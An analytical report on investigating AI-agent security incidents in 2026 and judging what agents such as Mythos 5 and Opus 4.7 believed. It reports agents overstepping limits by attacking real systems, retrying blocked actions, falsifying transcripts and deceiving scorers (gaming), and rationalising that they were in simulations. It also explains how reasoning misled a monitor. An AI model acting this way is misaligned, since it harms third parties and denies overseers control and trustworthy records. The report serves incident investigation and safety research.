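Researchers often test a chain of thought by asking a model a question with a hint toward one answer, then picking out the cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. If the model's reasoning never mentions the hint, it omits something that drove the answer, and researchers call it *unfaithful*. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Other studies the paper cites found these models more faithful than models that do not reason at length, though far from perfect.

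*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) takes the more sceptical position that the real reasoning happens inside the model. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers some support, citing evidence that leading models can complete several linked steps of reasoning without writing any of them down.

A model can take a hint without writing out any reasoning, but a long attack requires a lot of it. Mythos 5 could hardly have kept track of its email accounts, phone numbers and package versions over almost 1,900 actions without writing about them. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), argue that a chain of thought may be highly informative despite its "unfaithfulness". In an incident, the chain of thought is probably good evidence of the agent's plans and weaker evidence of its doubts, because an agent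 can have a doubt without writing out any reasoning.

Reasoning can also mislead when everything in it is true. *Lie to Me* (2026) separates faithfulness from *monitorability*, roughly how easily a reader can spot a problem from the reasoning. A model that omits a key factor may look faithful and still be hard to monitor. Opus 4.7 wrote openly that it was attacking a real company, but almost never mentioned whether it had permission.

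An admission is usually better evidence than an excuse, because both honest and self-deceiving agents produce excuses. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose an agent writes that it is in a simulation in 95% of runs if it sincerely believes this, and in 80% if it is talking itself into an attack. That statement multiplies the odds of sincerity by only about 1.2 (0.95/0.80). Now suppose an agent writes "the user authorised only the target server" in 20% of runs if it knows it is exceeding its authority, and in 1% if it doesn't. That statement multiplies the odds of a knowing violation by 20.

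How credible an admission is also depends on how the model was trained. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* cites a finding that models trained against a monitor of their reasoning learn to hide their cheating from it. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. They found that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack showed great interest in disguising their actions but little in disguising their reasoning. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were even logged. This makes those agents' admissions more credible, since they apparently saw little reason to censor themselves.

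#### Testing the reason an agent gives

*Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with their own explanations, describes a way to test a model's stated reasons. Researchers take a prompt *p*, find the factor that the model called decisive in its chain of thought, and write a second prompt, *p′*, that changes that factor. The reasoning counts as faithful if the model's behaviour on both prompts matches what the reasoning implies.

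Anthropic's resampling of Mythos 5 comes close to this test, and the model failed it. It had written that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong, yet evidence that the internet was real hardly changed its behaviour until a tool's output included an explicit statement that it was. The model therefore followed a different rule from the one it had written, closer to "go ahead unless it is certain that this is real".

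An agent's reasoning can mislead an automated monitor, just as it can mislead a trusting reader. Anthropic's offline monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw the model's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the commands and their results.

However, leaving out the reasoning does not always work. The same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it in its reasoning. When given only the commands and results, the monitor flagged nothing. A developer would do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and have a person examine any run where the results differ.

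### The same evidence without the history

To test whether Mythos 5 could have told that its environment was real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool output from the incident in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly treated only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet when it received them. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

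The two figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies whether each output looked real but did not ask the original model. But leaving out the 27% of outputs that the original model did not classify barely changes the result. It classified fewer than 2% of the rest as real.

Mythos 5 also had a legitimate reason to expect a simulation, since the prompt said there was no internet access. Someone who is nearly certain of something should need more than one odd result to change their mind, but Mythos 5 had far more than one. Suppose it started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a real internet, and each output was just 1.1 times as likely to come from a real internet as from a simulated one. After 100 independent outputs, the odds would have shifted by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, making a real internet about 14 times as likely as a simulated one.

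That calculation fails if the model imagined a perfect replica, because a perfect replica would produce every output with the same probability as the real thing. Mythos 5 reasoned in roughly this way. After finding several real domains, it called the internet "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment", and it treated the security scanners that installed its package as scripted actors. A theory that fits any evidence is convenient for an agent that wants to continue, but someone who sincerely made a bad assumption would cling to it in the same way.

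The research model gives a fairer comparison, because Anthropic examined a period in which the model was explicitly reasoning about whether the internet was real. Fresh copies classified 66% of its evidence as pointing to a real system. The original model classified 31% as pointing to a real system, 38% as pointing to a simulation and 24% as ambiguous, and took no position on the rest. So the bias appears even when the model is explicitly considering the question, although it is smaller than in Mythos 5's run.

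These tests show that Mythos 5 was capable of knowing better, and it should have known better if negligence is judged by what the same model concludes under less pressure. But the tests do not show that it did know better at the time, because the copies had none of the history that was distorting its judgement.

The distortion could also have an innocent origin. Developers train models largely in simulated environments, and Anthropic suspects that this inclines them to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. In one training task, Mythos 5 decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's card, justifying this by saying it was in a sandbox, which it was. Anthropic found reckless or dishonest acts excused in this way in about 0.025% of the model's training episodes, concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. In some of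 these tasks, a fault had made the intended solution unavailable. An agent with this habit could conclude that it is in a simulation without any wish to deceive itself. But the habit doesn't excuse the further conclusion that anything is allowed, which is dangerous in a model that often can't tell a simulation from the real world.

### Interrupting the agent with questions

Anthropic also cut the transcripts off at many points, inserted a message from a human, and recorded how copies of the model replied. The copies often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?"

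| Agent | What it wrote during the run | What copies answered | What happened when Anthropic pressed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated. | Mostly that no real system was at risk | 56% withdrew an earlier admission of possible harm, and 7% stopped or did less |
| Research model | The internet was a replica, and neighbouring machines belonged to other competitors. | That the targets were not real, except while debating the question or after recognising a company | All conceded at least some bias, 60% conceded it fully, and 28% decided that the environment was real |
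| Opus 4.7 | The company was real and part of the exercise. | 89% said the company was real, and 75% said they had authorisation | All conceded that they did not have permission |

Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. The share stayed around 60% until about action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was near zero when the model published the package. The early answers are weaker evidence of awareness than they seem, because nobody asked the question in the original run, and asking it may have brought the risk to mind. The model's unprompted remark at about the same stage that a real upload would be "NOT okay" is better evidence that it knew of the risk when it adopted the plan.

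Telling the model that its answer was a private note its operators would not read raised the share of answers admitting possible harm from 13% to 27%. Anthropic thinks this means the model holds back such concerns when it talks to people, but the promise of privacy might itself encourage confession. Asking the same two questions in an exercise that really was sealed, where there was no harm to admit, would help separate these explanations. If the promise of privacy doubled admissions there too, the increase would reflect suggestibility.

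The model was also less likely to admit possible harm just after a dangerous action (13%) than after a harmless one (17%). This could fit rationalisation, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence.

Its behaviour when challenged is more telling. When a copy admitted there might be some harm, usually with a hedge such as "10% chance", Anthropic asked why it was continuing. More than half of the copies replied that the environment was certainly simulated. Anthropic points out that the two answers contradict each other, so they cannot both be honest reports of the model's beliefs. The contradiction alone doesn't prove dishonesty, since a person might sincerely change their mind when asked to think again. But the copies had no new evidence, and they moved towards the answer that let them continue.

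#### Opus 4.7's concession

By contrast, every copy of Opus 4.7 conceded that its actions were not permitted when Anthropic asked who had authorised it and whether that authorisation covered a real company's live system. In one exchange, a copy first put the chance that it was authorised at 95%, saying that taking part in the exercise was authorisation enough. After the second question, it said it should have stopped as soon as it reached a real system, and listed things it should not have done, including probably deleting a real user's record.

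This could mean that the model had known all along, or that it had learned something from the question. The question was leading, because it reminded the model that the system was real and asked what to do if it could not name a specific grant. In reruns of key moments, the model questioned ownership or permission on its own only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked an open question about what the system was, the model gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. The evidence therefore fits better with an agent that had never properly considered permission than with one that had and was hiding its conclusion. Even so, a 25% chance that the company was unconnected is high for an agent about to download its user records.

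Admissions also depend on which model is answering. Anthropic asked nine models follow-up questions about the same points in the same transcripts. On Mythos 5's transcript, Mythos 5 itself admitted in about 23% of its answers that the reasoning was biased, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 admitted it almost every time. Since all the models read the same text, this difference reflects their candour or judgement, not what the original agent knew.

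A model's statements about what it would do are even weaker evidence. Anthropic asked the research model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those 225 it then continued with its task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do.

### Signs inside the model

Interpretability tools offer evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. As a model processes text, it produces *activations*, lists of numbers that represent what it is computing at each point. Anthropic used two tools to read them. A *natural language autoencoder* turns an activation into a paragraph of English. The *template lens* compares an activation with the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of texts. If an activation closely resembles the average for "perhaps",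 the model may be representing uncertainty even though its text doesn't express any.

The template lens detected signs of words like "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the autoencoder's description included a signal that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text suggested this.

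Anthropic considers these results weak, partly because autoencoders sometimes produce false details and the template lens scores only single words. The autoencoder's output can also be hard to interpret. At one point, Mythos 5 wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the autoencoder's output described a real payment page that had just loaded. The page was real and the model had just read it, so the activation may have contained information about how the page looked without the model having concluded that it was on the real internet.

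Anthropic also looked for signs of rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers to its questions. It counted an answer only if at least three of five autoencoder readings showed these signs at ten or more positions. Of the 2,430 answers in which the model said that its environment was simulated and its actions harmless, 103 (4%) qualified. For some of these, the autoencoder readings described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic suggests that the phrase may simply describe the text, since the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and would probably have continued afterwards.

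The research model's results have the same problem despite a better comparison. Anthropic found signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers where the model said it would not attack a real target and then continued. It found no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. But a model that is stopping has no reason to argue for continuing, so an autoencoder that only summarised the text would produce the same difference. A more useful control would be a model arguing correctly that its environment was simulated. If the autoencoder also produced the phrase "justification for continuing" for that argument, the phrase would not be evidence of bad faith.

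*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's internal computation in words at each step of its reasoning, then trains a classifier on those descriptions to detect unfaithful reasoning. Such a classifier has to learn from examples labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and real incidents have no such labels.

Anthropic now routinely uses internal readings to judge whether a model thinks it is being tested. It reported that 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a later model, contained readings that linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The same objection applies to the incidents, because even if Mythos 5 had an unspoken doubt,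 an investigator would still need to know whether that doubt affected its actions.

Anthropic currently trusts an agent's written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its interpretability results, because researchers have more experience interpreting the reasoning and answers. This ranking is reasonable when each piece of evidence is considered alone. But if an agent deceives itself, the self-deception will affect both its reasoning and its answers, so they may agree and both be wrong.

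### Hiding, and from whom

People who destroy records or lie about what they did often know they did something wrong, and courts allow juries to infer that they knew. For an agent, this inference depends on whom the agent was hiding from and what it thought they would object to.

Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face attack altered records of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, and that the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents expected the scorer to reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. Wanting to hide the method therefore shows that they knew it broke the test's rules, but not that they knew breaking into Hugging Face was wrong. The evidence that they knew the break-in was wrong is what some of them wrote about the limits of their authority.

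The agents also reasoned frequently about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. This reasoning is hard to interpret because evading a target's defences is part of an attacker's role in a security exercise. It is better evidence of an agent's state of mind when the defences belong to the developer who set the task.

Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to avoid detection by people. In the clearest cases, agents described harmful submissions to Hugging Face in bland, false terms. The investigators could not rule out stronger examples, and how reliable altered transcripts are is a separate problem. Still, agents trying to hide their cheating from people would probably not have discussed it so openly in their reasoning.

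Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of its four incidents. That counts against a plan to deceive the company, but it is little evidence of whether the agents knew they were doing harm. An agent has no reason to hide what it did if it believes it is in a simulation or has permission, and it may not bother to if it doesn't care about the harm.

In AISI's test, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. This deception seems to be the clearest case of guilty knowledge in the series, because the agent knew its code was unwelcome and was hiding something from a person who had objected, though it may have thought that person was a character in the exercise. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had written that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet seems to have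 concluded that the developers were part of the evaluation. When AISI first disclosed the incident, it was not sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, as Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Concealment is therefore evidence that an agent expected an objection. To establish guilty knowledge, an investigator also has to show that the agent thought the objector was real and had the right to object.

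### Carrying on when there is no way out

An agent that seems determined may be persisting only because it cannot quit. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, and a fault in the harness blocked every attempt. These attempts are strong evidence that it was not determined to capture the flag by any means.

The agent first tried to quit because it could no longer reach its target, before it had entered a stranger's machine, so the attempt is not evidence that it was worried about anyone else. During the attack, it described what it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps, and raised the possibility that a machine might belong to somebody unconnected with the test in only 1%. It did not ask in any of them whether it had permission. When Anthropic questioned copies of the agent, 79% said that the machines had been built for the exercise,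 21% said that the machines belonged to a real participant, and all of the copies said that they were authorised.

Persistence is easier to interpret when the agent has a working way to quit. The research model had no way to quit in its original run, so its long search is weak evidence of determination. When Anthropic added a penalty-free exit, the copies that stayed turned down a clear chance to stop.

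Another useful test is to block an agent's action and see what it does next. Anthropic examined how the incidents would have gone under *auto mode*, a safeguard in its coding product that refuses a risky action, tells the agent why, and lets it continue with something else. Auto mode would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions. In a small number of reruns, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying something similar, though its workarounds were simple. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to gathering information.

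An agent that tries again after receiving a reason for a refusal has been told of the objection, but it may still think that the safeguard is mistaken. Anthropic doesn't use auto mode in its cyber tests because it would block so much legitimate work, so an agent in such a test could reasonably take some refusals for false alarms. An investigator should therefore check whether the agent disputed the reason, overlooked it, or accepted it and looked for another way.

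The agents in the Hugging Face attack are harder to excuse, because they could end their runs by submitting an answer. Some did end their runs, but as experiments to learn something about the scorer that would help other agents. They volunteered even though the experiments were likely to make them fail their own tasks. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. Even so, giving up a run to help others cheat goes beyond persisting with an assigned task.

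Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on. None of them did. One noted that there was no user to notify, and another decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. The lack of a reporting channel partly excuses the agents, as does the lack of an exit in Anthropic's tests, but those that mentioned it did not look for another way to report. If a harness offers both a way to stop and a way to report a problem, an agent's failure to use either is much better evidence that it chose to go on.

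## Whether the record and the investigator can be relied on

Most of the evidence about the 2026 incidents comes from the companies whose models were involved, or from investigators those companies gave access to. Checking a verdict such as "the agent knew" therefore depends on which records the companies kept, how investigators searched them, and what they were free to publish.

### What an outsider needs

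Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an incident into *system factors*, such as training and the system prompt; *contextual factors*, such as the task and the tools; and *cognitive errors*, which are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. "Cognitive" here does not imply a human-like mind.

Mythos 5's malicious package has a possible cause in each group. Anthropic had left out training tasks that reward accepting failure, the prompt was wrong about internet access, and the agent misread the evidence. To test these, an outsider would need training documents and change logs for the first, the prompt and network settings for the second, and the agent's reasoning and inputs for the third.

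Without such records, investigators may be unable to determine intent. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot that allowed a malicious email to extract confidential data. Public advisories explained what the attack did, but not why the assistant complied. It may have failed to tell the hidden commands from its user's requests, or it may have recognised the commands as malicious and obeyed anyway.

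Ezell and colleagues say the incident report itself should include some of this information: the exact model version, settings such as how much randomness the model used, a description of each tool, and logs with the sensitive parts removed. Developers should keep the rest for investigators, including complete logs from every component and a record of how the agent gained access to each tool.

#### The July report against the list

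Anthropic's report of 30 July 2026 names possible causes of all three incidents, but it contains little that would let a reader test them.

| Information | What Anthropic published in July | What outsiders still could not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | A paraphrase | Exactly what the agents were told about their surroundings |
| **Reasoning and actions** | Summaries, a few quoted words, and a promise to release one lightly redacted transcript | How much evidence of a real internet each agent saw, and how it responded |
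| **Model and settings** | Two model names and "an internal research test model" | Whether the same model would do the same thing again |
| **Tools and network** | A statement that a misconfiguration had left internet access open | Which connections were open, and who had configured them |
| **Training** | A statement that the models had their usual safety training | Whether training had encouraged the behaviour |

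The missing prompts matter most for judging the agents' excuse. In one passage of its report, Anthropic writes that the prompt told Claude its environment was a simulation and that it had no internet access. Elsewhere, the report mentions only the statement about internet access. An agent that was told its environment was simulated has a much better excuse for attacking a convincing website than one that had to infer it from being told it had no internet access. A reader with the prompts could check which of these Claude was told.

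Anthropic had reasons to withhold details. It published six days after finding the incidents and wanted to protect the organisations affected. In the Opus 4.7 case, even the prompt might have identified the victim, because the invented company had nearly the same name as the real one. But Anthropic could have redacted the name and published the rest of the prompt, which is the kind of redaction Ezell and colleagues recommend.

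The gaps mattered when Anthropic withdrew its claim about what the models believed, because it relied on a closer reading of transcripts that no outsider had seen in July. Anthropic also had to correct its September assessment, which came with the Mythos 5 transcript, a day after publishing it. The assessment had said that the research model penetrated several neighbouring systems, but the model had tried to enter several and got into only one.

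Outsiders can sometimes recover facts from public traces. The July report did not name the package that Mythos 5 uploaded, but a member of an online group that looks for signs of AI agents on the open web identified it. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026), a newsletter on the incident, confirms the identification. Public traces can show that an upload happened, but not what the agent thought it was uploading to.

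Records also have to be kept until someone looks for them. Ezell and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. The January intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6 was discovered in August, and Anthropic still had the transcript because it came from one of the company's own tests. If a customer's agent had done the same thing and nobody had noticed for seven months, the default policy would have left no transcript.

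### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had far better access to evidence about the Hugging Face incident than any reader of a company's report. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, and they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

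OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

These limits restricted which causes the investigators could examine. They looked at the test's contribution at OpenAI's request, but how the behaviour arose in training was out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and the agents' later intrusion into its infrastructure. Wijk and colleagues could examine one contextual cause, the impossible tasks, but not the main system cause. OpenAI published its own findings about training, but the investigators did not see that report before publication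 and had no mandate to check it.

The investigators also could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out resampling. Wijk and colleagues' explanation of the agents' actions therefore rests on what the agents wrote and did, without the kind of experiment that helped lead Anthropic to reconsider its verdict.

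OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so some of the published evidence is paraphrase. OpenAI also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues state that, unless noted, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions.

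### Whether that was independent

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models, which it used for the investigation.

The better argument against calling the work independent is that OpenAI chose the dates, supplied the data, helped choose the questions and could edit what was published. An investigator who wants to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful. Wijk and colleagues admit this in a footnote, writing that METR depends on good working relationships with companies and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They say these concerns "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing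 and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

In the same report, the investigators defend the arrangement, arguing that early access is very valuable and that OpenAI was forthcoming. The company first planned a single two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts. When the investigators pointed out what was missing, it invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,000 more. To check how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 board messages at random and looked for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

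That is good evidence that OpenAI did not hand over a flattering selection of transcripts from the agreed period. The objection about scope remains, because even a complete set of July transcripts cannot show what happened in training in May. The report is therefore strong evidence of how the agents behaved in July, but much weaker evidence of who or what caused it.

METR's other work shows that a company's right to redact can have very different effects. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR had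 the right to disclose this and to describe which conclusions depended on redacted material. Investigators need this right so that readers can discount conclusions whose evidence is missing.

METR's terms for investigating Anthropic's four incidents are broader than its terms at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's September assessment, METR may see transcripts from outside the incident period, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. In July, Anthropic also mentioned letting METR run the models involved, which would let it repeat the resampling. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, so Anthropic's account of what its agents knew still rests mainly on its own analysis.

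### Records that the agents could change

Some of OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify their transcripts, which investigators usually treat as neutral recordings. The agents could make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in 96 transcripts. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but returned another.

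The figure of 96 is probably too low, because an AI model did the search and missed at least one agent that the investigators knew had altered its record. A perfect forgery might also leave no trace. Wijk and colleagues reply that if agents had progressed from crude tests to perfect forgeries, some intermediate attempts should have turned up, and none did. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the agents improved gradually and left evidence of their failed attempts.

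The transcript showed the agents setting up a forgery, and they didn't try to disguise their reasoning. An investigator can therefore still rely on much of an altered transcript. The least reliable part is the record of commands and results after the agent became able to falsify it. The best check on that part is a log kept by another system, such as Hugging Face's servers.

Ordinary faults also left gaps in the transcripts. Most were missing some activity, partly because the agents' machines had been reset, and some broke off early. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. The order of events matters for intent, because a warning is evidence of what an agent knew only if the agent received it before acting.

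Agents could also have deleted or edited messages on the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because they had already gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely because the agents had little reason to do so and failed in every attempt the investigators saw, but the investigators had no transcripts from the final days.

### AI models as investigators

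People could not have read all 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). So Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could but often had to trust the agents' summaries.

The analysis agents made some obvious errors. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, which was a more worrying problem for judging intent.

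In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not make clear that the behaviour was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was. It argued that the attacker had approval from other agents on the board and that, as far as the attacker knew, the repository's owner might have approved too.

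This bias weakens findings that something was rare more than it weakens direct quotations. A quotation in which an agent admits exceeding its authority remains good evidence, because a person can read it. But Wijk and colleagues also found few signs that agents were hiding from people, and an analyst that accepts innocent explanations too readily would miss some of those signs. For the same reason, they are more likely to have undercounted knowing violations than to have exaggerated them. They also warn that the analysis agents may have erred in the other direction by making the attackers seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

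GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, so the investigators were relying on copies of a participant. They caught none of the analysis agents lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another developer would not have had that conflict of interest, but it might still have tended to sympathise. Anthropic's monitor, which also runs on a Claude model, accepted Mythos 5's false claim to be in a simulation. Anthropic also relied on AI graders whose output it could not fully check.

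### How the search shapes the findings

An investigator's choice of which transcripts to read can determine the result in advance. OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. Nearly every agent in such a set will look like an attacker, so the set can show how agents attacked but not how many of those with the opportunity did. For the last visit, OpenAI selected transcripts by whether the agent had used the message board. The investigators could then meaningfully report that over 90% of the established board users had joined in, but even this larger set provides no evidence about agents that never found the board.

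Definitions can have as large an effect. In one search of the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their records. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria and counted some other ways of fooling the scorer.

Another difficulty is knowing where to look. Anthropic's July review missed the fourth incident because the AI agents the company used to find the relevant test runs overlooked some. Anthropic discovered the omission only while gathering material for METR's outside investigation, which had not yet begun.

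The second search started from about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Finding the four known cases is a useful check on the search, but those cases were long and conspicuous, with agents attacking outside systems for hours. The search could still have missed a short intrusion, or one that the reviewing model passed over because the agent's reasoning made it look as if nothing was wrong. "No other cases of similar severity" therefore means that no other case passed both stages of the search and was recognised at the end.

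The way incidents are detected can also distort the apparent balance between missing guards and defeated ones. Suppose 50 incidents occur through open routes and 50 through defeated guards, and security alarms catch 20% of the first kind and 80% of the second. Investigators will learn of 10 open routes and 40 defeated guards. They might conclude that agents usually break out, although the two kinds are equally common. A company that searches its transcripts only for accidental internet access will get the opposite impression. The incidents published in 2026 came to light through a mixture of alarms, searches and chance, so their proportions are a poor guide to how often each kind happens.

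### What the law asks developers to report

Two sets of rules give the classification legal weight. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds, three of which require actual harm: death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

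The fourth requires no injury and is the one where the agent's conduct matters. It covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to produce it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law defines catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

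An agent does not deceive anyone by using a connection somebody left open, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents. Those incidents would therefore be hard to fit into this category, however reckless the agents were. OpenAI's agents come closer because they falsified records to fool a scorer. A lawyer could still dispute whether a scorer counts as monitoring, whether a hacking test is designed to produce that kind of deception, and whether the episode showed a large enough risk. Calling an incident "circumvention" is not enough to place it in this category, since an agent can break through a safeguard without deceiving its developer.

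The European Union's rules depend less on the agent's state of mind. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which it defines by their harm. The accompanying Code of Practice, which developers may choose to sign, also calls for an explanation. Ezell and colleagues quote its third draft, which called for "a root cause analysis" covering the model's outputs and "the factors that contributed to their generation". A report that named only the misconfigured network would omit some of those factors, because the model's training and reasoning also contributed to its outputs. The final Code, published in July 2025, still requires a root-cause analysis. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what evidence it should use.

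A reporting deadline can also pass before a company revises its account of the cause. California allows 15 days from discovery. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, so had the law applied, a report would have been due by 8 August. At that point, the company's published view was that the harness was mainly at fault, and it did not add alignment failures to its account until 31 August.

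## A proposed standard of evidence

A developer with 15 days to report an incident can usually find out how its agent reached an outside system, but seldom what the agent believed. The standard proposed here, which no developer or regulator uses, would let the developer publish what it knows about the route without guessing at the agent's state of mind.

Under the proposed standard, an incident report gives separate findings on how the route around the restriction came to exist and on the agent's state of mind, and states the investigators' confidence in each. A verdict that an incident was closer to a harness failure than an alignment failure would not meet the standard, because it combines the two findings.

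### Models from law, aviation and intelligence

Courts require more proof when a wrong finding would do more damage. In most US civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not. Some serious claims, such as fraud in many states, need "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning the claim must be highly probable. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. That standard would be too strict for incident reports, because a model doesn't face imprisonment and almost every question about its state of mind would stay open. The proposal therefore uses the two civil standards. Findings of knowledge and purpose must be highly probable, because they most affect how people treat a model. All other findings need only be more likely than not.

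The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, ends its final reports with a statement of "probable cause". The statement can name both people's conduct and faulty equipment. When an Asiana Airlines jet crashed while landing at San Francisco in 2013, the board gave the crew's mismanagement of the descent as the probable cause. It listed the complexity of the plane's automation, which Boeing's manuals had described inadequately, as a contributing factor. The board usually publishes a preliminary report of the facts within about a month, but gives the probable cause only in the final report, which takes a year or more.

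US intelligence agencies distinguish between how likely something is and how good the evidence for it is. Under their analytic standards, "likely" means a chance of 55 to 80%, while "high confidence" describes the sources and reasoning behind a judgement. A forecaster can be highly confident that the chance of rain is 50%. An investigator can also have evidence that all supports the same conclusion but comes from a single untested source.

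### What each finding requires

Investigators should classify how the agent left the test environment separately from how it entered the outside system, using records that the agent did not write.

A finding about the agent's state of mind has to specify what the agent believed and when. "Opus 4.7 knew" is too vague. For example, the agent wrote at action 1,820 that it had found a real website. This is evidence about whether it thought the company was real, but not about whether it thought it had permission.

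Every such finding starts as "undetermined", and investigators need evidence to move it to any of the levels below. That includes "mistake", which developers might otherwise treat as the default.

| Level | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| **Mistake** | Something in the prompt or tool outputs explains the false belief. Copies of the model under less pressure make the same error, and copies that receive a correction mostly stop. |
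| **Negligence** | The agent received a warning sign before it acted, and copies under less pressure recognise the sign. There is no good evidence that the agent itself noticed the risk. |
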